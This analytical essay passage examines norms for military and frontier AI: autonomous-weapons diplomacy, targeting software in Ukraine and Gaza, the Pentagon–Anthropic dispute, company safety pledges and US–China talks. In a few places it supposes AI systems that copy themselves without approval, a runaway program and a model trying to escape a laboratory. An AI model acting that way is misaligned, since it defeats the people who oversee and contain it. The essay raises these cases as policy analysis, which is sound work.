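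Twelve years of pressure have nevertheless led every major military power to say that humans must keep some control over autonomous weapons, and to accept a common definition of them. If a state now deploys a weapon that nobody can stop, critics can quote a text that state approved. The majority of states has also kept the subject on the agenda, although two powers would rather let it drop or keep it vague.

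A majority could also act inside the CCW. Article 8 of the convention requires a conference on a new protocol if a majority of parties ask for one, and in September Panama suggested exploring this. Seventy of the 128 parties were then ready to negotiate, just enough for a majority. But the conference would probably follow the usual practice of consensus and end the same way.

### Would leaving the CCW help?

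Supporters could write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as a possible forum, where the more than sixty UN members that are not parties to the CCW could also take part. In November, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president to protest the exclusion of non-parties from negotiations.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, shows what such a move can achieve. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text. Supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia has not joined, and the United States signed but never ratified. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which also came out of the Assembly.

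A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably attract fewer of the important states than the landmine treaty did, because armies would lose more by giving up autonomy than they lost by giving up mines. Five European countries have also left the landmine treaty because Russia is not a member. Ukraine was among the countries open to a protocol on autonomous weapons in November, but adopting one by consensus would have required Russia's agreement. If Ukraine joined a treaty without Russia, it would be accepting limits that its enemy had refused.

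Such a treaty could still influence outsiders. The United States never joined the ban on cluster munitions, but Textron, the last American maker, announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them, partly because political opposition had made foreign sales difficult. Companies that write targeting software would feel less of this pressure if their own government were their main customer.

Moving the talks also has a diplomatic price. South Africa wants a treaty, but it warned in September that spreading the discussion over several forums would deepen divisions. Whether that price is worth paying depends on how likely a CCW protocol is, and on how much a treaty without the military powers would be worth. Let a protocol that includes those powers be worth 1 to a supporter, and a treaty without them *v*. Suppose that a protocol has a probability *p* of emerging in 2028, that the supporter values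 a result then at a fraction *d* of the same result now, and that leaving now would end the chance of a protocol. Waiting until 2028, and leaving then if the talks fail, is worth *d*[*p* + (1 − *p*)*v*]. This is better than leaving now if

*v* < *dp*/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*)).

If *d* is 0.8 and the chance of a protocol is 10%, waiting is better when a treaty without the military powers is worth less than about 29% of a treaty that includes them. If the chance is 2%, that threshold drops to about 7%.

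A government that mainly wants to restrain American and Russian weapons would put *v* close to zero, and should keep trying in the CCW even if the odds are poor. One that mainly wants a clear legal standard, or wants to stop the weapons from spreading among middle-sized states, would put *v* much higher. Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" at the conference, so a 10% chance of success in the CCW looks optimistic, and governments of the second kind have good reason to start drafting now. They can do this without leaving the CCW. Russia and India both want to keep the subject there, so a credible alternative would give them a reason to make concessions before 2028.

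## Does military practice follow the declared norms or make its own?

Military practice mostly stays within the wording of the declared norms, but it also helps decide what they mean. Every major military power says humans must keep some control over autonomous weapons, but no agreed text specifies how long a person should study a target before approving an attack, or how well they should understand the software. Designers, trainers and commanders have to settle these questions anyway, and their answers can become the accepted standard before diplomats discuss the issue.

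### Norms that begin as routines

*Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) argues that researchers have concentrated on norms that states debate openly, as in Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle, but that norms also arise from the way armed forces develop, test, train with and use weapons. The paper separates fundamental norms about what is morally or legally right, such as the protection of civilians, from procedural norms about what works well inside an organisation, such as speed and obedience to orders.

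A procedural norm can gradually change a fundamental one. An army adopts a system because it reacts faster than a person, and its staff learn to use it at that speed. Rival armies copy it for fear of falling behind. By the time the public takes an interest, this use is normal, and anyone who wants more human involvement has to justify the delay it would cause.

Bode and Huelss cite American drone strikes abroad, which became routine while lawyers were still disputing their legality. The strikes put no American pilots at risk, so they could seem efficient and right. In a 2013 poll, 75% of American voters approved of them. But a single poll, taken after the strikes had become common, cannot show that the practice created the approval.

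Procedural norms can also work against autonomy. Armed forces are built around control, and Bode and Huelss note that the US military cancelled several autonomous programmes after spending heavily on them. They still expect competition to overcome this reluctance.

### How air defence crews became supervisors

Air defence is the best-developed example of practice creating a norm. Bode and Huelss list Israel's Iron Dome, the Dutch Goalkeeper and Russia's Kashtan among weapons that can operate without direct human intervention. *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by Bode and Tom Watts, argues that decades of automation have left operators with a minimal role that other people came to regard as normal.

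In the Second World War, people identified aircraft and decided when to fire, even when early computers helped them aim. Radar and better computers later took over tracking, then ranking threats, and finally, in automatic mode, deciding to fire. The operator of such a system switches it on, watches a screen and can call off an attack.

The speed of modern missiles explains much of this change. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile arrives about 90 seconds later if it travels at 300 metres a second, or 28 seconds later at 1,000 metres a second. A crew that had to identify every missile and authorise every shot could run out of time, especially if several missiles arrived together.

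Crews can also lose the ability to use the control they still have. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. British investigators found that the crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. An American review found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic. Armies treated the deaths as the result of faults to correct and kept buying Patriots. In air defence, a minute to overrule a computer became acceptable as human control, though no government had declared that it was enough.

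Governments may have accepted automation in air defence because these systems mostly fire at missiles and aircraft, and protect people who might die if the crew were slower, rather than because they had grown used to it. Giving people a larger role does not always prevent mistakes either. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. The history of air defence is therefore weak evidence that governments would accept the same minimal control over a drone that hunts soldiers.

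### What armies have done in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

News reports often describe very different uses of AI as "autonomous". The important difference is which decisions are left to people.

| Use | What the software does | What a person does | Where it is reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Steers a weapon to the target in the last part of its flight | Chooses the target | Ukraine, on both sides |
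| Target recommendation | Proposes people or places to attack | Approves or rejects the proposal | Gaza; the American strikes on Iran in 2026 |
| Full autonomy | Searches for, selects and attacks targets | Launches the weapon and sets its limits | Ukraine, mainly in claims by makers and opponents |

Drones in Ukraine use terminal guidance mainly because jamming often cuts the radio link to the pilot just before impact. The pilot marks a target while the link still works, and the software keeps the drone on course. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that such technology raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her figures come from people who develop and use the drones, not from independent tests. If the share rose from 15% to 75%, an army would need about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of nearly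 seven. A person still chooses the target, so terminal guidance is compatible with most declared versions of human control. But a pilot who has lost the link cannot call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

The evidence for full autonomy is much weaker. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. A manufacturer may exaggerate to win customers, and a government at war has reason to discredit its enemy. Investigators can find a powerful processor in a drone's wreckage, but they usually can't tell from the wreckage whether a person chose the target.

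Older weapons raised the same problem. According to Bode and Huelss, the maker of the Israeli Harop, a drone that crashes into its target, advertised that it "searches, finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets". Azerbaijan reportedly used one in a deadly attack on a bus in 2016. Neither the advertisement nor the reported attack shows whether the Harop or a human operator selected the bus.

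In Gaza, the dispute is about software that recommends targets. The Israeli military has publicly described using a system called the Gospel, which helps intelligence staff find buildings and other targets to recommend. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published six unnamed intelligence officers' accounts of another system, Lavender. The six said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about twenty seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

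At that pace, checking the whole list would take about 206 hours, or one working week for five people. A 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' accounts are accurate, Israel kept a person in the process but removed most of what that person was supposed to contribute. In its denial, the army did not argue that twenty seconds was enough, so it evidently recognised a standard of careful review, whether or not its officers followed it.

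Less is known about the American air strikes on Iran in 2026. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) cite reports that AI helped select targets and allowed the United States to hit an unprecedented number of them in a short time. They also cite reports of civilian casualties, which increased concern about the use of algorithms in combat. These reports do not establish whether the software caused the casualties or how carefully officers checked its suggestions. A high rate of strikes makes the quality of those checks a more pressing question, because officers have less time for each target unless the military adds staff.

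### What the American directive requires

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, so it is a good place to look for internalisation. The policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon in accordance with the law of war, but need not control it manually. The weapon may then select and attack targets by itself, so the directive permits fully autonomous weapons.

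The Pentagon's rule also makes many of these weapons harder to approve. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must review each one before development starts and again before forces receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that protect ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks. The exemption supports Bode and Huelss's argument, because navies had used automatic defences for decades before the Pentagon wrote a rule that accommodated them.

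The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the requirement of human judgment. The Congressional Research Service mentioned no later revision in April 2026. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any change within 30 days, and to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. But Congress has not made the directive's requirements law, so the Pentagon can still change them on its own.

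Human Rights Watch called the original directive the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who opposes such weapons, replied that the directive's ten-year expiry date was routine and that the policy showed manufacturers the Pentagon was serious about building them, as Bode and Huelss recount. Gubrud's reading was more accurate. The policy has nevertheless survived three changes of party in the White House, and its reviews and tests give officials regular chances to ask whether a weapon is safe. Because the reviews are not public, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever turned a weapon down.

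### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, fell out over who should set the limits on military AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, as had Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its models helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Pentagon reportedly asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies but still excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. No frontier model, including Claude, is publicly known to operate inside an autonomous weapon.

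Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. He accepted that the military, not companies, must make operational decisions, and said the exclusions concerned only "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

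The Pentagon feared that a supplier could stop its forces from doing something the law and the contract allowed. A democratic argument also supports this fear, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. Anthropic's supporters can answer that any company may refuse to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe, and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had traditionally applied to foreign adversaries, and barred contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. It issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

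Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when a federal judge in California set aside one designation. The judge ruled that the law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not the good-faith enforcement of contract terms, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judge found the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out.

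The government won the second case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

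On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The two sides had announced no settlement by then.

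Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. The demand for "all lawful purposes" matters to the norm because American law does not prohibit these weapons. If suppliers accept that wording, then apart from the laws of war, the main American limit on them will be a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. The dispute may also discourage other companies from setting limits, since Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

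Anthropic's exclusion was a weaker commitment than it may appear. Amodei objected that the models were unreliable, not that machines should never decide whom to kill. This is a procedural objection in Bode and Huelss's terms, and it would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

### What the public finds appropriate

The survey by Jungherr and colleagues asked people how "appropriate" they found different military uses of AI, which is close to the definition of a norm. The polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses from 1 to 7. Three were non-lethal, such as recommending safe evacuation routes. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and a defence system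 that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

In every country, people on average rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones and the fully autonomous system lowest. Even so, the autonomous system's average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in overall support, and the rest was among people in the same country.

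People's general opinions of AI best predicted their support for its military use. Each additional point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point on a scale of willingness to use military force. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to overall support, though people who held it were less supportive of the fully autonomous system. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. The researchers suggest that some respondents may fear AI in the hands of rivals and want their own country to have it too, but the survey cannot confirm this.

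Wording probably affects the answers. A few years earlier, Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about lethal autonomous weapons on behalf of the campaign against them, and roughly three in five were opposed. The 2026 question described a defence system and "enemy units", which sounds more acceptable than a machine that selects people to kill. The two surveys also covered different countries and used different scales, so they do not show that opposition has fallen.

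The 2026 results fit Bode and Huelss's theory and the opposite theory equally well. People were more comfortable with target recommendation, which armies already use, than with full autonomy. This could be because military practice shapes public opinion, or because armies avoid what the public dislikes. Repeated surveys could help to show which explanation is right. If practice shapes opinion, support for a weapon should rise after a country's forces adopt it, and by more than in similar countries that have not adopted it.

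### Is a routine really a norm?

A sceptic can object that what states do does not show what they think is right. An army may let software choose targets because it is short of staff, and still regret it. Customary law makes the same distinction, and Bode and Huelss concede that American drone practice fell well short of the legal test for custom.

They reply partly by widening the definition of a norm to include standards of efficiency within an organisation. This is their weaker argument, because almost any military routine would then count as a norm, and the theory would be very hard to disprove. Their more persuasive argument is that military practice gives specific meaning to norms that states have already accepted in vague terms. For example, a government can sincerely believe in human control and learn what that means from how its own armed forces operate.

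The definition that experts agreed on in September 2026 shows how difficult this is to prove. It probably excludes most terminal guidance in Ukraine, because a person chooses the target and the timing. The experts may have adjusted the rule to fit wartime practice, or they may have adopted an older distinction. The American directive made a similar one in 2012, when it classed weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator as semi-autonomous.

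Governments' public statements help answer the objection in particular cases. Governments openly defend automatic air defence as legitimate, and even many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would let navies keep it, so this routine has become a norm in the ordinary sense. No government has publicly defended approving a human target after twenty seconds. If officers do this, it is still only a practice, and critics can judge it by the standard of careful review that governments claim to follow.

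## Can norms govern how advanced AI is developed?

So far, norms have affected what AI companies test and publish more than what they build or how fast they build it. Most leading Western developers now say publicly how they would handle dangerous capabilities, and the law now requires some of what they promised. But neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, has agreed to limit or slow its AI development. They have agreed to discuss the risks, to set up a channel for reporting incidents and, by American accounts, to work on joint "guardrails" that nobody has yet described.

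### Why development is harder to reach than use

An army uses its weapons on its government's orders, so a norm on their use applies directly to the government that accepted it. But private companies control most frontier AI, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) points out that a few of them decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A government that promises safe development is therefore making a promise about what those companies will do.

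Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gives states a larger role, arguing that they still play the decisive part in proposing, negotiating and carrying out non-binding commitments on AI. The two views are compatible, because governments can control the wording of a declaration while companies control the models. Chesterman also accepts that states could do much more if they chose to, since they have power over markets, infrastructure, chips and the companies themselves. He adds that companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals.

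Commercial secrecy makes development hard to observe. Outsiders usually learn what a model can do when its developer releases it, and by then the developer may have been using it internally for months. If the developer skipped a test it had promised to run, only its staff would know.

Governments may also believe that a lead in AI will last, which can make restraint a losing choice however patient a government is, as the model of reciprocity showed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to saying this in November 2026, when he called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

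The declarations may make slower development harder to consider. Natorski finds that they present AI as inevitable and as the start of a new era, with both opportunities and risks. If AI is inevitable, governments can only choose whether to manage it well. Constructivists would expect shared ideas to narrow governments' options in this way, though here the ideas favour developing AI over restraining it.

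### What governments and companies have promised

| What the norm asks | Main texts | Who accepted it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Bletchley Declaration, 2023; Seoul commitments, 2024 | 28 states and the EU; 20 companies | Government institutes, where companies give them access |
| Publish risk thresholds | Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Regulators, in the few places with such laws |
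| Report incidents | G7 code, 2023; US–China channel, 2026 | The G7 and participating companies; two governments | Nobody |
| Rule out certain capabilities or uses | Call for red lines, 2025 | Individuals and organisations | Nobody |
| Slow down | Open letter, 2023; proposals by company heads, 2026 | Individuals and some company heads | Nobody |

The Bletchley Declaration came from the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. The United States and China both signed it, acknowledging that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration gives developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including testing, but does not specify which tests they should run or what should happen if a model fails.

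Britain and the United States set up institutes to do some of this testing, and by the end of 2024 these had examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This outside testing was a real change in practice. The declaration also endorsed testing by the companies themselves, which leading companies already did. OpenAI, for example, had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

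Two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published the Hiroshima code, a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its eleven actions include sharing information about incidents and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting scheme for the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round by answering questions about their own practices, and the OECD published their answers without auditing them.

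Companies themselves made the most demanding promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen of them, later joined by four more, agreed to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether it has crossed them and can revise them later.

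States were asked to commit to less at the later summits. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined to. Chesterman reports that many attendees thought the event was closer to a trade show than a forum on managing AI. In New Delhi a year later, more than eighty states, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration whose initiatives were all voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so the American endorsement of the declaration is very weak evidence of a norm.

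The United Nations offers wider participation. Chesterman cites a UN estimate that in 2024 only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and at least a hundred states belonged to none. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and a global dialogue on AI governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States voted against the list of panel members in February 2026, even though the panel can only summarise evidence on civilian AI and not prescribe policy. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The new bodies give most governments a say, but few of those governments have a frontier AI developer on their territory.

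The norm of publishing a safety framework has gone furthest, because lawmakers have made it law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties on developers of the most capable models. A voluntary pledge from 2024 became a legal duty in two important jurisdictions within about two years. But California does not specify how cautious a framework must be, and a company may rewrite its own if it publishes the change with a justification.

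### Have companies kept their pledges?

The simplest test of the Seoul commitments is whether the signatories published safety policies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with frontier safety policies in 2025, which leaves eight of the twenty signatories without one. The three Chinese signatories were among the eight. Seventeen Chinese companies had made broadly similar commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. The Seoul count therefore understates what Chinese companies have promised, and it doesn't measure their conduct.

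*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that companies acted on eight commitments they had made to President Biden. It scores sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, or parameters, from theft, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero.

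A company that protects its weights well but keeps its methods secret, as it has some reason to do, would also score zero, so the zeros don't show that eleven companies left their models unguarded. The study measures disclosure better than compliance. This is a problem for the norm, because other companies and governments can respond only to breaches they can see.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) rated the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. Most companies did not say what level of capability would make them pause development, although their Seoul pledge depends on such a threshold.

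The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, asked a panel of independent experts to grade eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D on its plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people. The institute chose the questions, and a sceptic about such dangers might have chosen others. Still, the three studies use different methods and all find large gaps between companies, which suggests that the norm has not yet become common practice.

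Breaches have brought criticism but little else. Google released an early version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published its safety documentation only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and it had labelled the first release experimental. Google did not deny that it owed the public a report, so the dispute was over how the norm applied.

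### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures, regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

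Reciprocity predicts this kind of change. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and the danger remains if they carry on. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The threshold model of norm cascades shows why one company's change of policy can matter to the rest. If five companies were each willing to pause once another had, but not before, none would pause. Anthropic's old pledge made it a possible first mover in any circumstances, but under its new policy it might go first only when it was well ahead.

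In the same week as the withdrawal, Anthropic was refusing to drop its exclusion of fully autonomous weapons, and it lost its business with the Pentagon as a result. The withdrawal therefore does not show that Anthropic abandons every commitment that becomes expensive. A rival can more easily defeat the purpose of a pause, which would not prevent the danger if another company trained a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic can keep its own models out of those weapons even if another company supplies the Pentagon. A less generous explanation is that giving up a military customer is cheaper than falling behind the rest of the industry, and nothing in the public record rules that out.

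Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop a model whose risks it could not contain. It can still claim to honour that promise because it sets the risk thresholds itself. Britain and South Korea, which brokered the commitments, created no procedure for challenging a company that changed its policy.

### Red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The signatories included Nobel laureates and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They gave examples, such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and bans on systems that copy themselves without human approval, but left the choice of red lines to governments.

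Chesterman considers the lack of such lines the main gap in global governance, especially for AI that people could not control or contain. He would also require enough transparency to trace anything an AI system does to a person, company or state. Maas, whose 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* is the subject of Chesterman's essay, is more cautious about how such rules are drafted. He thinks bans on AI techniques work badly, because most techniques are dual-use or do not correspond to a particular harm. He thinks red lines have a better record, but someone has to specify the harm, so he suggests focusing on what systems can do.

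Norms for AI development are difficult to define. For example, if a rule on self-copying prohibits only the act, a company can still train a model that is able to copy itself and promise not to let it. If the rule prohibits the capability, the company must stop when a test detects it, but the test may miss the capability or find it where it does not exist. Some dangerous capabilities are also useful. A model that can find weaknesses in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so prohibiting this capability would also prevent its use for defence.

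Chesterman argues that large changes to global institutions have usually followed a crisis, and that there is neither a consensus on the danger of AI nor much will to act together. He notes a possible exception, since by mid-2026 concern about cyber attacks after Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos Preview model seemed to be changing the US government's thinking.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026

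A few days after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). After President Xi's return visit to Washington in September, each government published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its sentences on AI appear in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

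| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list does not use the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Trump uses the term as a new name for AI in general. The difference would matter if the term covered only the most powerful systems, because the two governments might then disagree about which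 incidents to report.

Neither text requires anyone to test a model, limit a capability, admit an inspector or slow down, and neither defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents was more exact. It required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

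### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

Bessent gave more detail in New York on 10 November. He said Washington expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described the channel as a way for each country to notify the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

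Neither September text includes pre-release testing, so the speech added substance by raising it, but only as an American expectation. Sharing methods would also not oblige either country to use them. Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On the American side, Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the same interview he said the agreement covered "any military decisions". That is much broader, since choosing a single target is a military decision but not a major operation.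 Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Growing technology outages, which had recently led him to replace the White House cyber director, may explain the change as well as diplomacy does. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of the guardrails and no date for negotiating them. Neither leader announced an agreed list of incidents or a date for opening the channel.

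Some analysts think China benefits from talks even if they produce no agreement. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen says that China's aim for the year's three summits as a whole was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". The United States has not offered much on AI either, so it is hard to tell whether China is stalling or both sides are being cautious.

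Even with a working channel, governments would probably report only some kinds of incident. Suppose that admitting an incident does a government harm *c*, through embarrassment and revealed weaknesses. If it stays silent, the other side may, with probability *q*, trace the incident and mistake it for a deliberate attack, which would do harm *L*. Reporting is then worthwhile if *qL* > *c*. If *L* is twenty times *c*, a government should report whenever *q* exceeds 5%. A runaway program that was disrupting the other country's power companies would easily meet this condition. A model's failed attempt to escape from a laboratory would not, because nobody abroad would know of it, although the other side might learn most from such near misses.

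The calculation also assumes that the other side will answer a call during a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which suggests that both governments recognise the problem.

### Calls for a slower pace

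In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading developers did not pause. Most of the signatories did not run a laboratory that could comply, whereas the biologists who called for a pause in 1974 were mostly asking themselves and their colleagues to stop.

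In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

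A second company made the promise about evaluators almost immediately, because Anthropic went first and the second company gave up little by following. Slowing down demands much more, and no company did it alone. Companies also cannot easily agree to it among themselves, since competitors that agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. The second and third steps therefore need governments.

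Trump answered within two weeks, saying after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China has refused less explicitly. Xi speaks of human control and safety, but the Chinese text from September contains nothing about pace, and a national plan from August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. That plan concerns the use of AI more than the training of larger models, but it suggests that the government does not want the technology to advance more slowly.

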